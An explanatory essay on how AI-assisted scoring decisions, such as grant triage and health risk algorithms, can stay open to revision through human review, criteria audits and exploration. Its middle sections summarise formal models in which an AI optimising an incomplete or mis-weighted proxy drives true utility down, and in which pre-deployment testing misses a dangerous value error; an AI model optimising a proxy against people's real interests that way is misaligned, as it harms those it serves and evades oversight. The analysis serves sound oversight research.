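# How AI-assisted decisions can be kept open to revision: human review, criteria audits and exploration

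## What does it mean for a decision to stay open to revision?

Hospitals, courts, employers and research funders use AI systems to score cases, then act on the scores. A hospital offers extra care to the patients with the highest scores, and a funder sends the best-scoring proposals to its experts and rejects the rest. Each score depends on a standard that someone chose, sometimes years earlier and without much thought, for what makes one case better than another. That standard may have been wrong from the start, or it may no longer fit because circumstances have changed. A decision stays open to revision as long as the people responsible for it can discover such problems and change the standard.

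Research funding is a useful example because funders are short of reviewers and many applicants now write with AI. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* quotes a prediction by Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who studied the trend, that reviewers may soon have to make "largely arbitrary choices" among huge numbers of good proposals. Some funders already automate part of the sorting. CRANE, a research network funded by the public body UK Research and Innovation, used an AI tool to reject half of the proposals in a 2026 call before any person read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026).

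*AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes how the "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona uses three language models, each of which sorts proposals by quality. If all three put a proposal in the bottom class, two experienced reviewers look at it, and it still goes to full peer review if either has a reasonable doubt. In the 2023 call, the models flagged 98 of 493 proposals, and the reviewers sent 35 of those on to full peer review.

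Suppose a foundation pays for research on diseases that other funders neglect, and it receives 10,000 applications. An AI system scores each one from 0 to 10 on each of the five criteria in a written rubric: originality, soundness of method, feasibility, the team's record, and expected benefit to patients. Twenty people each read 50 of the top 1,000 applications, and together they pick the winners. The foundation rejects the other 9,000 without anyone reading them.

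### The layers of a scored decision

Each of those 9,000 rejections depends on earlier choices. The foundation has a purpose and picks criteria, which are standards for judging one case better or worse than another. Some criteria are hard to measure directly, so it uses proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what it cares about. It gives each criterion a weight and sets a threshold for acceptance. The criteria, proxies, weights and threshold make up the scoring scheme, which produces the decision on each application. There can be a mistake in the purpose, in any part of the scoring scheme or in an individual decision.

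| Layer | In the invented foundation | A possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Pay for research on neglected diseases | Other funders have since taken up some of these diseases |
| Criteria | The five parts of the rubric | No part asks whether anyone else would pay for the project |
| Proxies | Past grants and papers stand in for a capable team | Past grants partly reflect luck |
| Weights | 20% for each part | Feasibility and record together outweigh benefit to patients |
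| Threshold | The top 1,000 go to readers | The number of readers sets the cut, whatever the quality of number 1,001 |
| Single decision | One application gets 3 for method | The AI system misread the statistical plan |

Changing the weights can reverse a decision. Suppose the total is the weighted average of the five scores, and the thousandth-best application has a total of 7.0. Application A proposes work on a disease for which nobody has built a patient registry. It gets 9 for originality, 7 for method, 3 for feasibility, 4 for record and 9 for benefit. With equal weights that averages 6.4, so the foundation rejects it. Application B proposes another study of a disease with plenty of data. It gets 5, 8, 9, 9 and 5, and goes through with 7.2. If the weights change to 25%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 35%, A rises to 7.5 and B drops to 6.4. Unless the cutoff moves a long way, A now goes through and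 B is rejected, although nobody has reread either application or changed a score.

Proxies are harder to check, because people use them when they can't directly measure what they care about. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes targets that nobody can observe, such as true criminal behaviour, from targets that could be measured if not for practical barriers, such as patients' detailed health needs. A foundation with a bad proxy for the second kind of target can at least pay for better data.

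The team's record is a mixed proxy for its ability. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) cites a 2018 study of Dutch research funding by Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, which compared early-career applicants just above and just below a funding line, with nearly identical review scores. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much further funding as the narrow losers. Part of the gap arose because the losers applied less often afterwards, and the study did not find that the first grant gave winners their advantage by enabling better research. A list of past grants therefore reflects both a team's ability and which side of a funding line it once fell on, and the rubric cannot separate the two.

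### Errors of prediction and errors of criterion

A rejection can be wrong in two ways. The AI system may have made a prediction error, which means it misjudged the application by the foundation's own rubric, for example by misreading a statistical plan and marking down a sound method. Or it may have applied the rubric as the foundation intended, but the rubric was bad. This is a criterion error. The term covers a bad proxy, weight or threshold as well as a bad criterion, since all of them are part of the standard used to judge applications.

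The best-known real case comes from American health care, where hospitals and insurers use an algorithm to decide which chronically ill people get specially trained nurses and extra appointments. Its designers used patients' past health spending as the proxy for medical need, a common benchmark according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Sick people cost more to treat, but *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, because they had less access to care and the health system spent less on them at the same level of illness. Correcting the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

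A more accurate forecast of spending would not have fixed this, because it would have reproduced the gap in spending more exactly. The usual fairness checks may not expose the fault either. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) points out that an algorithm can satisfy fairness criteria for groups and still predict the wrong quantity.

Trattner and LaRosa describe what looks like a criterion error in grant review. One researcher wants to study how AI-driven news systems serve a language with few speakers, for which there is no dataset or agreed measure of success. Another proposes to study an English-language system and already has data and early results. Any panel could fairly call the English project more feasible. But if panels keep doing so, the less widely spoken language stays poorly studied because it was poorly studied before. Each decision is defensible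 under the feasibility criterion, yet the criterion steers money away from neglected questions. At a foundation dedicated to neglected diseases, such a criterion would work directly against the foundation's purpose.

A subtler problem arises when the standard measures the wrong moment. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) gives the example of an algorithm that screens families for investigation. If its designers train it on observed outcomes and ignore what the investigations changed, it will screen out families who would probably have benefited from services, because similar families in the data did well after getting help and so look like low risks. The foundation could make a similar mistake by scoring how likely a project is to succeed when it wants to know how much difference the grant would make, since some of the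 safest projects would go ahead without it.

Better AI mostly helps with prediction errors. Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, had six language models score 2,267 applications to two British research councils and compared the results with the experts' scores using rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. The best model's correlation with the reviewers' average was 0.26. Its correlation with individual reviewers averaged 0.19, compared with 0.24 between one reviewer and another. These were small models with public weights, well behind the best systems of late 2026, so a funder today could quite likely get closer agreement. But such a test measures only agreement with reviewers. If the reviewers habitually mark down work on obscure diseases, a model that imitates them better will mark it down more reliably.

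People write explicit criteria to make decisions consistent, but poor criteria risk producing systematically poor decisions, as Castañeda, Stec and colleagues (2025) note in *Supporting AI-Augmented Meta-Decision Making with InDecision*. A flawed rubric applied 10,000 times produces errors in the same direction each time, while twenty human readers with a vague brief would at least make errors in different directions.

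It can be hard to tell which kind of error has occurred. Before the "la Caixa" Foundation let its models affect real decisions, it ran them in parallel with the ordinary 2022 call. The algorithm flagged one proposal for removal and two reviewers confirmed the removal, but the ordinary process funded the project. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues report that the project was very unlike those that normally succeed, and that the ordinary reviewers were divided because the impact seemed too local. The models' only criteria are statistical similarity to earlier proposals and the scores those received, and by that standard the flag was defensible. But similarity to the past may be a poor standard for research, and a single case can't settle whether the error lay in the prediction or in the standard.

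### Changing one decision and changing the scheme

Suppose the author of application A complains, somebody at the foundation reads the proposal, and the foundation funds it after all. This is a case-level revision, which changes one decision and leaves the scheme as it is. Next year's applicants without a patient registry will still be scored on the same rubric. If the foundation instead cuts the weight on feasibility, it makes a criteria-level revision, which affects every later application.

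The organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön developed this idea in the 1970s, before AI scoring, as the difference between single-loop and double-loop learning. Argyris (1982), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, explained the difference with a thermostat set to 68 degrees. Turning the heat on and off to hold that temperature is single-loop learning, because it corrects errors without changing the setting. Double-loop learning would require a thermostat that could also evaluate whether 68 was the right setting.

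Argyris thought that the vast majority of learning in organisations was single-loop, meaning that it corrected errors without questioning the underlying rules and goals. He included quality control systems, and even audits of those systems, among the things that support this kind of learning. An audit can therefore miss a bad criterion. An auditor who checks 10,000 scores against the rubric and finds every one correct has learned nothing about whether the rubric is any good. Argyris also described a large newspaper whose top managers competed with one another and hoped that a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would solve the problem. A year later some errors had gone, but the harder ones remained and the new system hid them.

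*From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) applies this distinction to AI. It argues that most firms reach single-loop learning at best, correcting the AI when it errs without redesigning how people and the system work together. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction between real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting the AI-written report on one patient, and systemic oversight, in which people watch results across many cases and recalibrate, redesign or retrain the system. These correspond closely but not exactly to case-level and criteria-level revision, because engineers can retrain a model to hit the same target more accurately, changing thousands of future decisions without changing the criterion.

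The number of changed decisions is a poor guide to whether a decision process stays open to revision. After a backlash from academics, CRANE promised to review all the applications in its call again, as Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported. The review would be a generous remedy for those applicants, but it would not by itself change the standard for the next call.

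For criteria-level revision to happen, someone has to notice that the scheme is wrong, someone has to have the authority to change it, and the change has to be possible in practice. Gaube and colleagues set out similar preconditions for human oversight in general: overseers need information they can access, detect and interpret, as well as the authority and skill to act and an intervention that is feasible at the time.

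Any one of the three can be missing while the other two are in place. The foundation's 20 readers might notice that nearly every proposal in their piles comes from an established laboratory, but have no say over the rubric. Similarly, Trattner and LaRosa point out that a real panel, deciding one application at a time, cannot by itself remedy the neglect of a whole field. The foundation's board might have full authority but never see an application. Gaube and colleagues warn against giving people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to prevent it, because this creates an illusion of control.

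Criteria are easier to revise in some AI systems than in others. If a system works from a written rubric, somebody can edit the rubric in an afternoon, though a change halfway through a funding call would be unfair to people who wrote their applications for the old one. A model trained on past reviewers' scores is harder to change. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues say that their method needs evaluation criteria to stay stable from year to year, so that the models do not learn obsolete ones. A funder has no past scores for a new criterion, which gives it a practical reason to leave the criteria alone.

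### Three ways to find an error

In human review, a person examines a case that an AI system has scored or decided, and can change the result. In the invented foundation, the 20 readers do this for the top 1,000 applications. Unless they simply accept the ranking, a tendency called automation bias, they can catch prediction errors among applications that scored too high, and they may suspect a criterion error from what the applications in their piles have in common. They never see the applications that were wrongly scored too low to reach the top 1,000.

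A criteria audit is a planned check of whether the scoring scheme still serves the purpose of the decision. An auditor at the foundation could compare the share of applications that concern diseases no other funder supports among all 10,000 applications with the share among the top 1,000. A much lower share in the top 1,000 would point to a criterion error, though the auditor would still have to rule out the system misreading such applications. The auditor can also ask whether the staff still believe in the rubric, since people's criteria change as they judge actual cases, which researchers call criteria drift.

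Exploration means selecting or examining cases that the scoring scheme would pass over, in order to learn from them. The foundation could draw 200 applications at random from the 9,000 and give each reader ten more, with the scores hidden. Some may deserve a higher score under the rubric, which would reveal prediction errors. Others may have the low score that the rubric implies but still seem worth funding to the readers, which would be evidence against the rubric. However, reading shows only what experts think of a proposal. To learn whether the rejected projects would have worked, the foundation has to fund some of them.

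## Why can't the criteria be settled before the AI is put to work?

Finding errors in these ways takes readers' time and, when the foundation funds projects it would have rejected, grant money. There are three main arguments that the foundation can't avoid most of this by getting the rubric right at the start. They apply even if the staff spend a month debating the criteria and weights and test them on last year's applications before leaving the AI system to apply them. The first argument comes from watching people grade, the second from a mathematical model of a system with an incomplete goal, and the third from a philosopher's account of hard choices. They differ considerably in strength, and none implies that preparation is useless.

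### People work out their criteria by judging cases

In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues coined the term "criteria drift" for something they noticed while testing EvalGen, a software tool that helps developers check a language model's outputs automatically. EvalGen suggests criteria and writes several candidate checks for each one, either as a short program or as instructions for a second language model. Meanwhile, the developer marks sample outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that agree best with those marks.

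Nine practitioners who had built products with language models tried it for up to 40 minutes each. A model had listed up to three well-known people, organisations or other entities from each of 100 tweets. The participants had to produce a set of checks for all 100 outputs, but they graded only some of the outputs by hand, and a few stopped after ten.

The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they had to start grading to find out what their criteria were. Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion after seeing a kind of bad output they had not foreseen, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them, for example, first marked down any output in which not every entity was a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Another participant noticed that some outputs copied hashtags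 from the tweets while others dropped the symbol, so that #Nike became Nike, and began to wonder what the rule about hashtags should be, saying, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

One participant twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with earlier marks, without believing it was bad. Perfectly consistent grades can therefore come from someone who has changed their mind.

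The same thing could easily happen at the foundation. Someone who writes "feasibility" into the rubric probably has ordinary drug trials in mind. They may not notice that the criterion counts against neglected diseases until they read application A, which has no patient registry. They might not have discovered this even after a month of discussing the word "feasibility".

Shankar and colleagues conclude that criteria cannot be completely determined before people judge outputs. That is a strong conclusion to draw from nine developers, one small task and less than an hour of grading. Only three participants went back for a second round of criteria, so nobody knows whether the criteria would have settled after a few hundred outputs. The researchers anticipate this objection and reply that participants were adapting their criteria to the particular outputs in front of them, so the criteria could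 drift again if the outputs changed. They compare this to a court of law, where new cases keep arriving and the standards never fully settle.

Even if they are right, one compromise is to judge a few hundred real cases, let the criteria drift, and then freeze them. A funder that receives much the same applications every year might get most of the benefit that way. It would have to reopen the criteria when the applications changed, for instance because most applicants had started writing with AI or a new type of treatment had appeared.

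### Discovering a standard or lowering it

A more awkward objection is that the participants may have bent their standards to fit what the model produced, rather than discovered anything. A developer who relaxes "all proper nouns" to "most" may have realised that the strict rule threw out useful entities, or may have got used to a model that couldn't follow the instruction. Shankar and colleagues describe participants as reinterpreting criteria to fit the model's behaviour better, which suits the second explanation at least as well as the first.

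In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, and ten lay people who had received help from a dietitian or tutor to write criteria for judging AI answers. Each participant wrote criteria for three prompts, on topics such as choosing a breakfast cereal or explaining quadratic equations. They saw only the prompt at first, then read three AI answers to it and could revise their criteria or add new ones. Five language models went through the same two steps.

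Some of the new criteria clearly corrected the AI. After reading an answer that recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling for weight loss, one dietitian added that answers should include neither. But other new criteria copied what the answers already did. One answer began by calling a product a poor choice, and a dietitian then added that answers should give the verdict right away. Before seeing any answers, the dietitians wrote no criteria about visual formatting or ease of understanding. Afterwards they wrote an average of 1.4 about formatting and 4.2 about ease of understanding, while their criteria about asking the patient follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6. The later count covers only new or revised criteria, so the dietitians had not necessarily abandoned the earlier ones. Still, the answers seem to have drawn their attention towards presentation.

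Szymanski and colleagues compare this copying to overfitting, in which a machine-learning model fits its training data so closely that it works badly on other data. They leave open how much of the drift was genuine, which their study design couldn't show because everyone in a field read the same three answers to each prompt. If several people then ask for bullet points, they may have recognised a good idea or picked up the same habit from those answers.

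A different experiment could separate the two by randomly assigning people to grade outputs from a weak or a strong model, then showing each group the other model's outputs. Someone who has learned something about the purpose of the task should keep the new criterion when the outputs change. If graders go back from "most" to "all" when they see the stronger model's outputs, their standard depended on the model. Where researchers can observe outcomes, they could also check whether users find entity lists that pass only the looser rule as useful as lists that pass the stricter one. An easier test is to ask people why they changed the criterion. A developer might answer that readers also need entries such as "climate change", which is a reason about the task, or that the model never gets them all right, which is a reason about the model. This test is the weakest, though, because people are good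 at inventing respectable reasons.

Without such an experiment, it is fair to conclude that criteria drift and that some unknown part of the drift is bad. Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write their criteria before seeing any outputs, then check them afterwards for omissions and mistakes. This won't stop people from bending their standards, but it records what they wanted before the AI influenced them, so a colleague can see which standards changed and ask why. The foundation has reason to keep such a record too, because its readers may come to expect polish if AI makes most applications read smoothly, and may then mark down a good proposal in plain English.

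### A fixed goal that leaves something out

Even if drift is not a problem and the staff know exactly what they want, they still have to write it all down, and they will probably leave something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) presents a mathematical model of the effects of such omissions.

In the model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute that people care about. People's utility, U(s), is continuous and rises with every attribute. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if c(s) ≤ 0, where c is a continuous cost function that also rises with every attribute. Each attribute i cannot fall below a floor, bᵢ. People can't change the world directly. They give an AI system a proxy utility function, P, that depends on only J of the attributes (J < L). The system then changes the world gradually,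 pushing P towards its highest possible value.

If this process settles at a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out will be at its floor. As long as one of them is above its floor, the system can still raise P by lowering that attribute and using the freed resources to increase one the proxy includes.

That need not be a disaster, since the unnamed attributes might matter little. Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which people can end up arbitrarily badly off:

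- The set of states {s : c(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u} is compact for every utility level u
- if and only if, for every u, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy on J < L attributes, and every unnamed attribute k, there is a number B such that optimisation is u-costly whenever b_k < B.

"Compact" means closed and bounded. Roughly, if you change the world far enough in any direction, you reach a state that is either impossible or worse than u. "U-costly" means that as the system drives P to its maximum, U ends up at or below u. Since u can be as low as you like, the final utility can be too, provided that the unnamed attribute can fall far enough.

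### A worked example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that ranks content for its users. The designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of users' engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Utility is U = A + B + C + D. Users have limited attention and the page has limited space, so the model requires that A² + B² + C² + D² be at most 100. The designers put only A and B into the proxy. Community well-being is extremely hard to measure, unlike revenue, which is easy.

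For example, suppose that each attribute has a floor of zero and that the site starts at (3, 3, 6, 6), so U is 18. The system raises A and B at the same rate. Once it has used up the spare resources, it cuts C and D equally to keep raising A and B.

| Stage | A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy, A + B | Utility, U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Spare resources run out | 3.74 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
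| All four equal | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Past the peak | 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| Near the end | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the changes raise both utility and the proxy. Utility peaks at 20, the most the constraint allows, and then falls while the proxy keeps rising. By the time A and B reach about 6.7, utility is back at 18. From there the proxy gains only another 0.8, while utility falls by 3.9, to 14.1. A manager who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement throughout. Choosing a different pair of attributes for the proxy would not have helped, because under this constraint utility ends at 14.1 for every pair.

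The model describes sustained pressure, which limits how directly it applies to the foundation. An AI system that ranks one fixed pile of 10,000 applications can only choose among them, so it can't push anything to its minimum. Over repeated rounds, though, much of the pressure can come from the applicants. If laboratories learn that feasibility and a long record win grants, they will send in safer projects each year, and the foundation may slowly lose the unusual ones without anyone deciding to drop them.

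### Knowing when to change the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy is to let people change the proxy at regular intervals. To decide which attributes the proxy should include, people look at each attribute's sensitivity, (∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂c/∂sᵢ), which is the utility they gain per unit of resources spent on it. In the website example, one more unit of any attribute adds 1 to utility and uses 2sᵢ units of resources, so the sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ).

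At the start, the sensitivity is 1/6 for A and B and 1/12 for C and D, so the designers were right to name A and B. When all four attributes reach 5, all four sensitivities are 1/10, so no trade between attributes can bring further improvement and the designers should stop the system. If nobody checks until A and B have reached 6, the sensitivity of A and B has dropped to 1/12 and that of C and D has risen to about 1/7.5. The designers should then name C and D instead, and the system will move back towards the balanced state.

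Theorem 3 makes this precise. Write s_J for the named attributes, s_K for the unnamed ones and s⁽⁰⁾ for the starting state. Let the named attributes be the J attributes with the strictly largest sensitivities at s⁽⁰⁾, and let the proxy be P(s_J) = U(s_J, s_K⁽⁰⁾), which is true utility with the unnamed attributes fixed at their starting values. Then there is a neighbourhood of s⁽⁰⁾ in which every efficiently reachable state with P(s_J) > P(s_J⁽⁰⁾) also has U(s) > U(s⁽⁰⁾). So close to the starting state, a gain on the proxy is also a gain in true utility. The theorem keeps the compactness condition and also assumes that U and c are twice continuously differentiable, that U is concave, and that c is convex. Concave utility means roughly that extra amounts of an attribute never become more valuable as they accumulate, and convex cost means roughly that they never take fewer resources to produce.

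Proposition 4 applies this step repeatedly. People review the system every δ units of time and name the J attributes that are most sensitive at that point. If the state changes at a speed below ε, it can move at most εδ between reviews. As long as every state within that distance of the current one lies inside the neighbourhood from Theorem 3, utility is sure to rise. The method works until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive, which in the website example happens at (5, 5, 5, 5).

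This is the closest thing in the literature to a proof that revising criteria helps, but the guarantee depends on conditions that real organisations often fail to meet. One is that people can see the attributes that the proxy leaves out. In the model, reviewers see the full state of the world at every review, including those attributes. If the people running the website can't tell how its community is doing, they can't work out 1/(2D).

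In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth makes this point against a more ambitious version of the remedy, in which the system holds every other attribute constant and eventually reaches the best possible state. People use proxies because they can't measure everything that matters, so a remedy that requires them to measure all of it, along with its sensitivity, assumes away the problem. The objection also applies to Proposition 4. Neth suggests instead that people optimise the best proxy available, stop when things seem to be getting worse, and try to build a better proxy. This requires only a sense of whether things are getting better or worse, though Neth concedes that even this can be hard to get when the effects are slow to appear or something unrelated is causing the decline.

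The system must also be efficient, meaning it sacrifices an unnamed attribute only to gain on a named one. Formally, no other possible state may do at least as well on the proxy while keeping every attribute at least as close to its starting value and at least one closer. A system that doesn't meet this condition could wipe out community well-being for a trivial increase in revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the best gain people can be guaranteed from such a system is zero, which they get by switching it off immediately.

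Finally, change has to be slow compared with review. Suppose that A and B each rise by 0.5 a month in the website example. Utility peaks after four months, so a review every two months would catch the peak, while an annual review would find C and D already at zero. The final collapse is also abrupt, with C and D at 3.7 after six months, at 1 after eight, and at zero about four days later. A review schedule that is frequent enough at first could therefore be far too slow later.

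### How much harm to expect

Theorem 2 guarantees harm only if the floors are low enough, and Neth points out that they may not be. If the website starts at (2, 2, 4, 4), its utility is 12, and optimizing only A and B, as before, raises it to 14.1. That is less than the 20 it could have reached, but still a gain. Neth also objects that compactness excludes every utility function with a lower limit, although proxies can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

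Neth suggests a condition called Actual Balance that is easier to apply. It holds if some unnamed attribute is above its floor today and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the current one. Optimising the proxy will then eventually leave people worse off than when they started. The website meets this condition at (3, 3, 6, 6), because the highest possible utility with C at zero is 17.3, which is below the current 18. It does not meet the condition at (2, 2, 4, 4). The foundation's staff could similarly ask whether their own rubric omits anything whose complete loss would outweigh every possible gain elsewhere. An obvious candidate is whether anyone else would pay for a project, since the foundation exists to fund neglected research.

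*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves that including every attribute people care about in the criteria is not always enough. The proof concerns proxies that rise with each of these attributes but may trade one off against another at the wrong rate. If the set of possible states is bounded, some proxy of this kind will drive utility down to a level η or below exactly when the Pareto frontier, the set of states where raising any attribute means lowering another, contains a state that bad. In the paper's example, an AI system that runs a restaurant values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With the wrong trade-off, it serves as many meals as it can and sacrifices satisfaction entirely.

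In the website example, utility ends lower than it started if the proxy counts A and B more than a little under three times as heavily as C and D. When it counts them twice as heavily, utility ends at 19.0, which is still better than the start. When it counts them ten times as heavily, utility ends at 15.5. At least in this example, a complete list with roughly correct weights is much safer than an incomplete list, though it carries no guarantee.

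Cross and colleagues also show that testing a system before it is used can miss dangerous errors in its values. Suppose researchers compare the system's values with people's values on randomly drawn states, and approve the system if the probability of a difference larger than α is below β. In a world that varies continuously, however small α and β are, some proxy for people's values will meet this standard and still lead to the worst possible state under strong optimisation. One such proxy is people's true values plus a very thin spike at the worst state. A random sample will almost certainly miss the spike, but a powerful optimiser will find it. The paper also gives a simpler example, a railway junction with four possible switch settings. The system rates three of them as people do, but gives the highest rating to the fourth, which causes a crash.

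These proofs show that such proxies exist, but not how often training would produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the spike is not a particularly natural function, and it would not be a realistic concern in a rubric with five criteria. The more useful lesson is that agreement on typical cases is weak evidence about extreme ones, which matters here because a scheme that picks the top 10% of applications is selecting for extremes.

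As an alternative to revision, Cross and colleagues favour designs that optimise less hard, such as a quantilizer, which picks from the top fraction of the available actions without insisting on the best. The mathematical argument therefore depends on how strongly the criteria are optimised. A fixed and incomplete set of criteria may do little harm if nobody optimises hard for it, but it becomes dangerous when an AI system or the applicants do so for a long time.

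### Values that no calculation can rank

Even if the staff have judged thousands of cases and left nothing out of the rubric, they still have to choose the weights, and there may be no correct weights to find. In *Human in the Loop!*, the philosopher Ruth Chang describes two options as "on a par" when people can compare them, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Typically, each is better in some respects, and the two are very different in kind but similar in value overall. One of Chang's examples is the choice between becoming a physician and becoming an architect.

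Philosophers often use the small-improvement argument to support the idea that two things can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equal. Imagine that one applicant wants to develop a cheap test that would slightly help 50,000 people with a mild parasitic disease. Another has a long-shot idea for curing a fatal disease that affects 300. The foundation's board studies both proposals and judges that neither is better. If the two were exactly equal, any improvement to one would make it the better proposal, even cutting €1,000 from the cost of the test. Few people would think that such a small saving makes the test the better proposal, so the two were not equal to begin with.

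A weighted average cannot represent this, because it gives each application a number, and two numbers are either equal or different. Application B beat application A under the foundation's equal weights and lost to it under the alternative ones. If the two are in fact on a par, both results show a difference that doesn't exist, and the foundation could not find out which weights were right by collecting more data.

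A sceptic could answer that one of the proposals is better and the board doesn't know which, or that "better" is vague. Chang tries to rule these explanations out by asking when a person may flip a coin. Chang thinks the way the options relate always permits an arbitrary choice when the difficulty comes from uncertainty, vagueness or a real inability to compare them, but never when the choice is hard because they are on a par. This test is open to doubt. A board that is unsure about a drug's side effects should usually find out more before flipping a coin, so its reluctance to flip one doesn't show that the options are on a par. The dispute matters less in practice than in philosophy, because on either view the board has no calculation that settles the case. Chang also accepts outside reasons for choosing at random, such as saving time, so a funder could still draw lots between close applications.

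The best reply to the parity argument is that a decision-maker can still commit to a rule. Before the call opens, the board could decide that fatal diseases take priority whenever two projects are otherwise comparable. The board would be deciding what sort of foundation to run, not reporting a fact about which projects are better, and applicants would benefit from knowing the rule in advance. The parity argument therefore fails to show that the criteria can't be settled beforehand, since people can adopt a ranking even when no calculation supplies one.

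The criteria are a choice, which affects who should settle them. If an engineer picks the weights, or a model learns them from past reviewers' scores, the foundation takes a position on how to weigh fatal against mild diseases without anyone in charge having decided it. Because the rule is a choice, the board can also change it later without first proving that it was a mistake. The board may well want to, since it has to commit to a rule before it knows which applications the rule will affect. For example, "fatal diseases first" could look sensible until the rule sends a whole year's budget to three projects that are unlikely to succeed.

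## How can relying on AI weaken people's ability to question its criteria?

Even a board that is free to change its criteria needs someone to notice when they are wrong, and that person needs a standard that doesn't come from the criteria themselves. The foundation's readers can object to the rubric because they have their own idea of worthwhile research and have judged enough proposals to recognise it. After years of working from AI scores, they might come to equate good research with research that scores well, or they might keep their standards but lose the skill to apply them unaided. The case that people lose their standards rests mostly on philosophy, models and short experiments. Researchers have measured loss of skill more directly, especially in medicine, but their results conflict.

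### When a score replaces the standard behind it

In *Value Capture*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024) describes a group holiday in Europe that two friends, John and Shelley, dominated with their fitness trackers. They wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they were behind on their daily goals. Nguyen guesses they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

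Nguyen calls this value capture and gives three conditions for it. First, a person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still developing. Second, they encounter an explicit version of some value in their surroundings, typically simplified or turned into a number. Third, they adopt that version without changing it, and it comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life.

Using a metric does not by itself meet these conditions. Someone might aim for a step count for a few months, then ask whether they feel any healthier, and drop the tracker if they don't. Nguyen calls this the controlled use of a proxy, because the person still judges the metric by the richer value. A foundation that treats its rubric this way can still revise it.

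A less obvious form is application capture, in which people describe their values as before but base their actual judgments on the metric. Nguyen's example is an academic who still claims to care about truth and wisdom but judges an article's success by its citation count. The foundation's board could likewise say sincerely that it exists to fund neglected research, then call a year successful because the winning projects' average score rose. Asking the board about its values would not reveal the problem. If the board judged the rubric by how well the winners scored on it, almost any rubric would pass.

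Nguyen's main evidence comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied the law school rankings that *US News and World Report* publishes. Before the rankings, American law schools pursued different missions, and applicants had to think about what they wanted from a legal education. Afterwards, many schools gave up missions that lowered their rank. The schools may have done so only because a lower rank meant fewer donations and less student interest, but most prospective students seemed to care about the rank itself.

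Warning people about a number's limits may not help much. The United Nations published its Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, with a long report on how much the ranking oversimplified. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whose account Nguyen uses, people largely ignored the report, and governments became intensely interested in their rank even though it brought no concrete reward.

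Nguyen thinks a better metric would not solve the problem either, because institutions need measures that many people can apply in the same way. People in England once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support a family, so it was smaller where the soil was fertile, and only locals could say how big one was. A distant administrator needed acres, which are the same size everywhere but don't show whether a family could live on them. The foundation's rubric is like the acre. Readers can apply it to 10,000 applications about any disease because it omits what only a specialist in one disease would know.

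The harm, Nguyen argues, is that people stop fitting their values to their circumstances. Nguyen took up rock climbing and was miserable at first, trying to move up the standard difficulty scale. Climbing as gracefully as possible turned out to be a much better goal, but Nguyen could learn that only by climbing. The developers in the EvalGen study similarly discovered their criteria by grading outputs. If an AI system does most of the judging, people get less of the experience that would have changed their minds.

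Nguyen does not claim that value capture is always wrong, since a simple goal can be motivating and easy to explain. A funding call also differs from a hobby because applicants have a fair claim to consistent treatment, which a reader who tailored the criteria to personal taste would violate. Readers can therefore reasonably let the rubric dominate their scoring of individual applications. The danger is in letting it also dominate their discussion of whether the rubric is any good.

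### Changes that people do not notice

In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) raise a related worry about the effect of AI decision support on domain-specific autonomy, the capacity to govern one's own actions within an area of skill or expertise. Its two components are skilled competence (the ability to make informed judgments in that area) and authentic value-formation (the ability to form values there that are one's own). They suggest that a change in people's values can be authentic only if they can in principle become aware of it, because otherwise they can't decide whether to endorse it.

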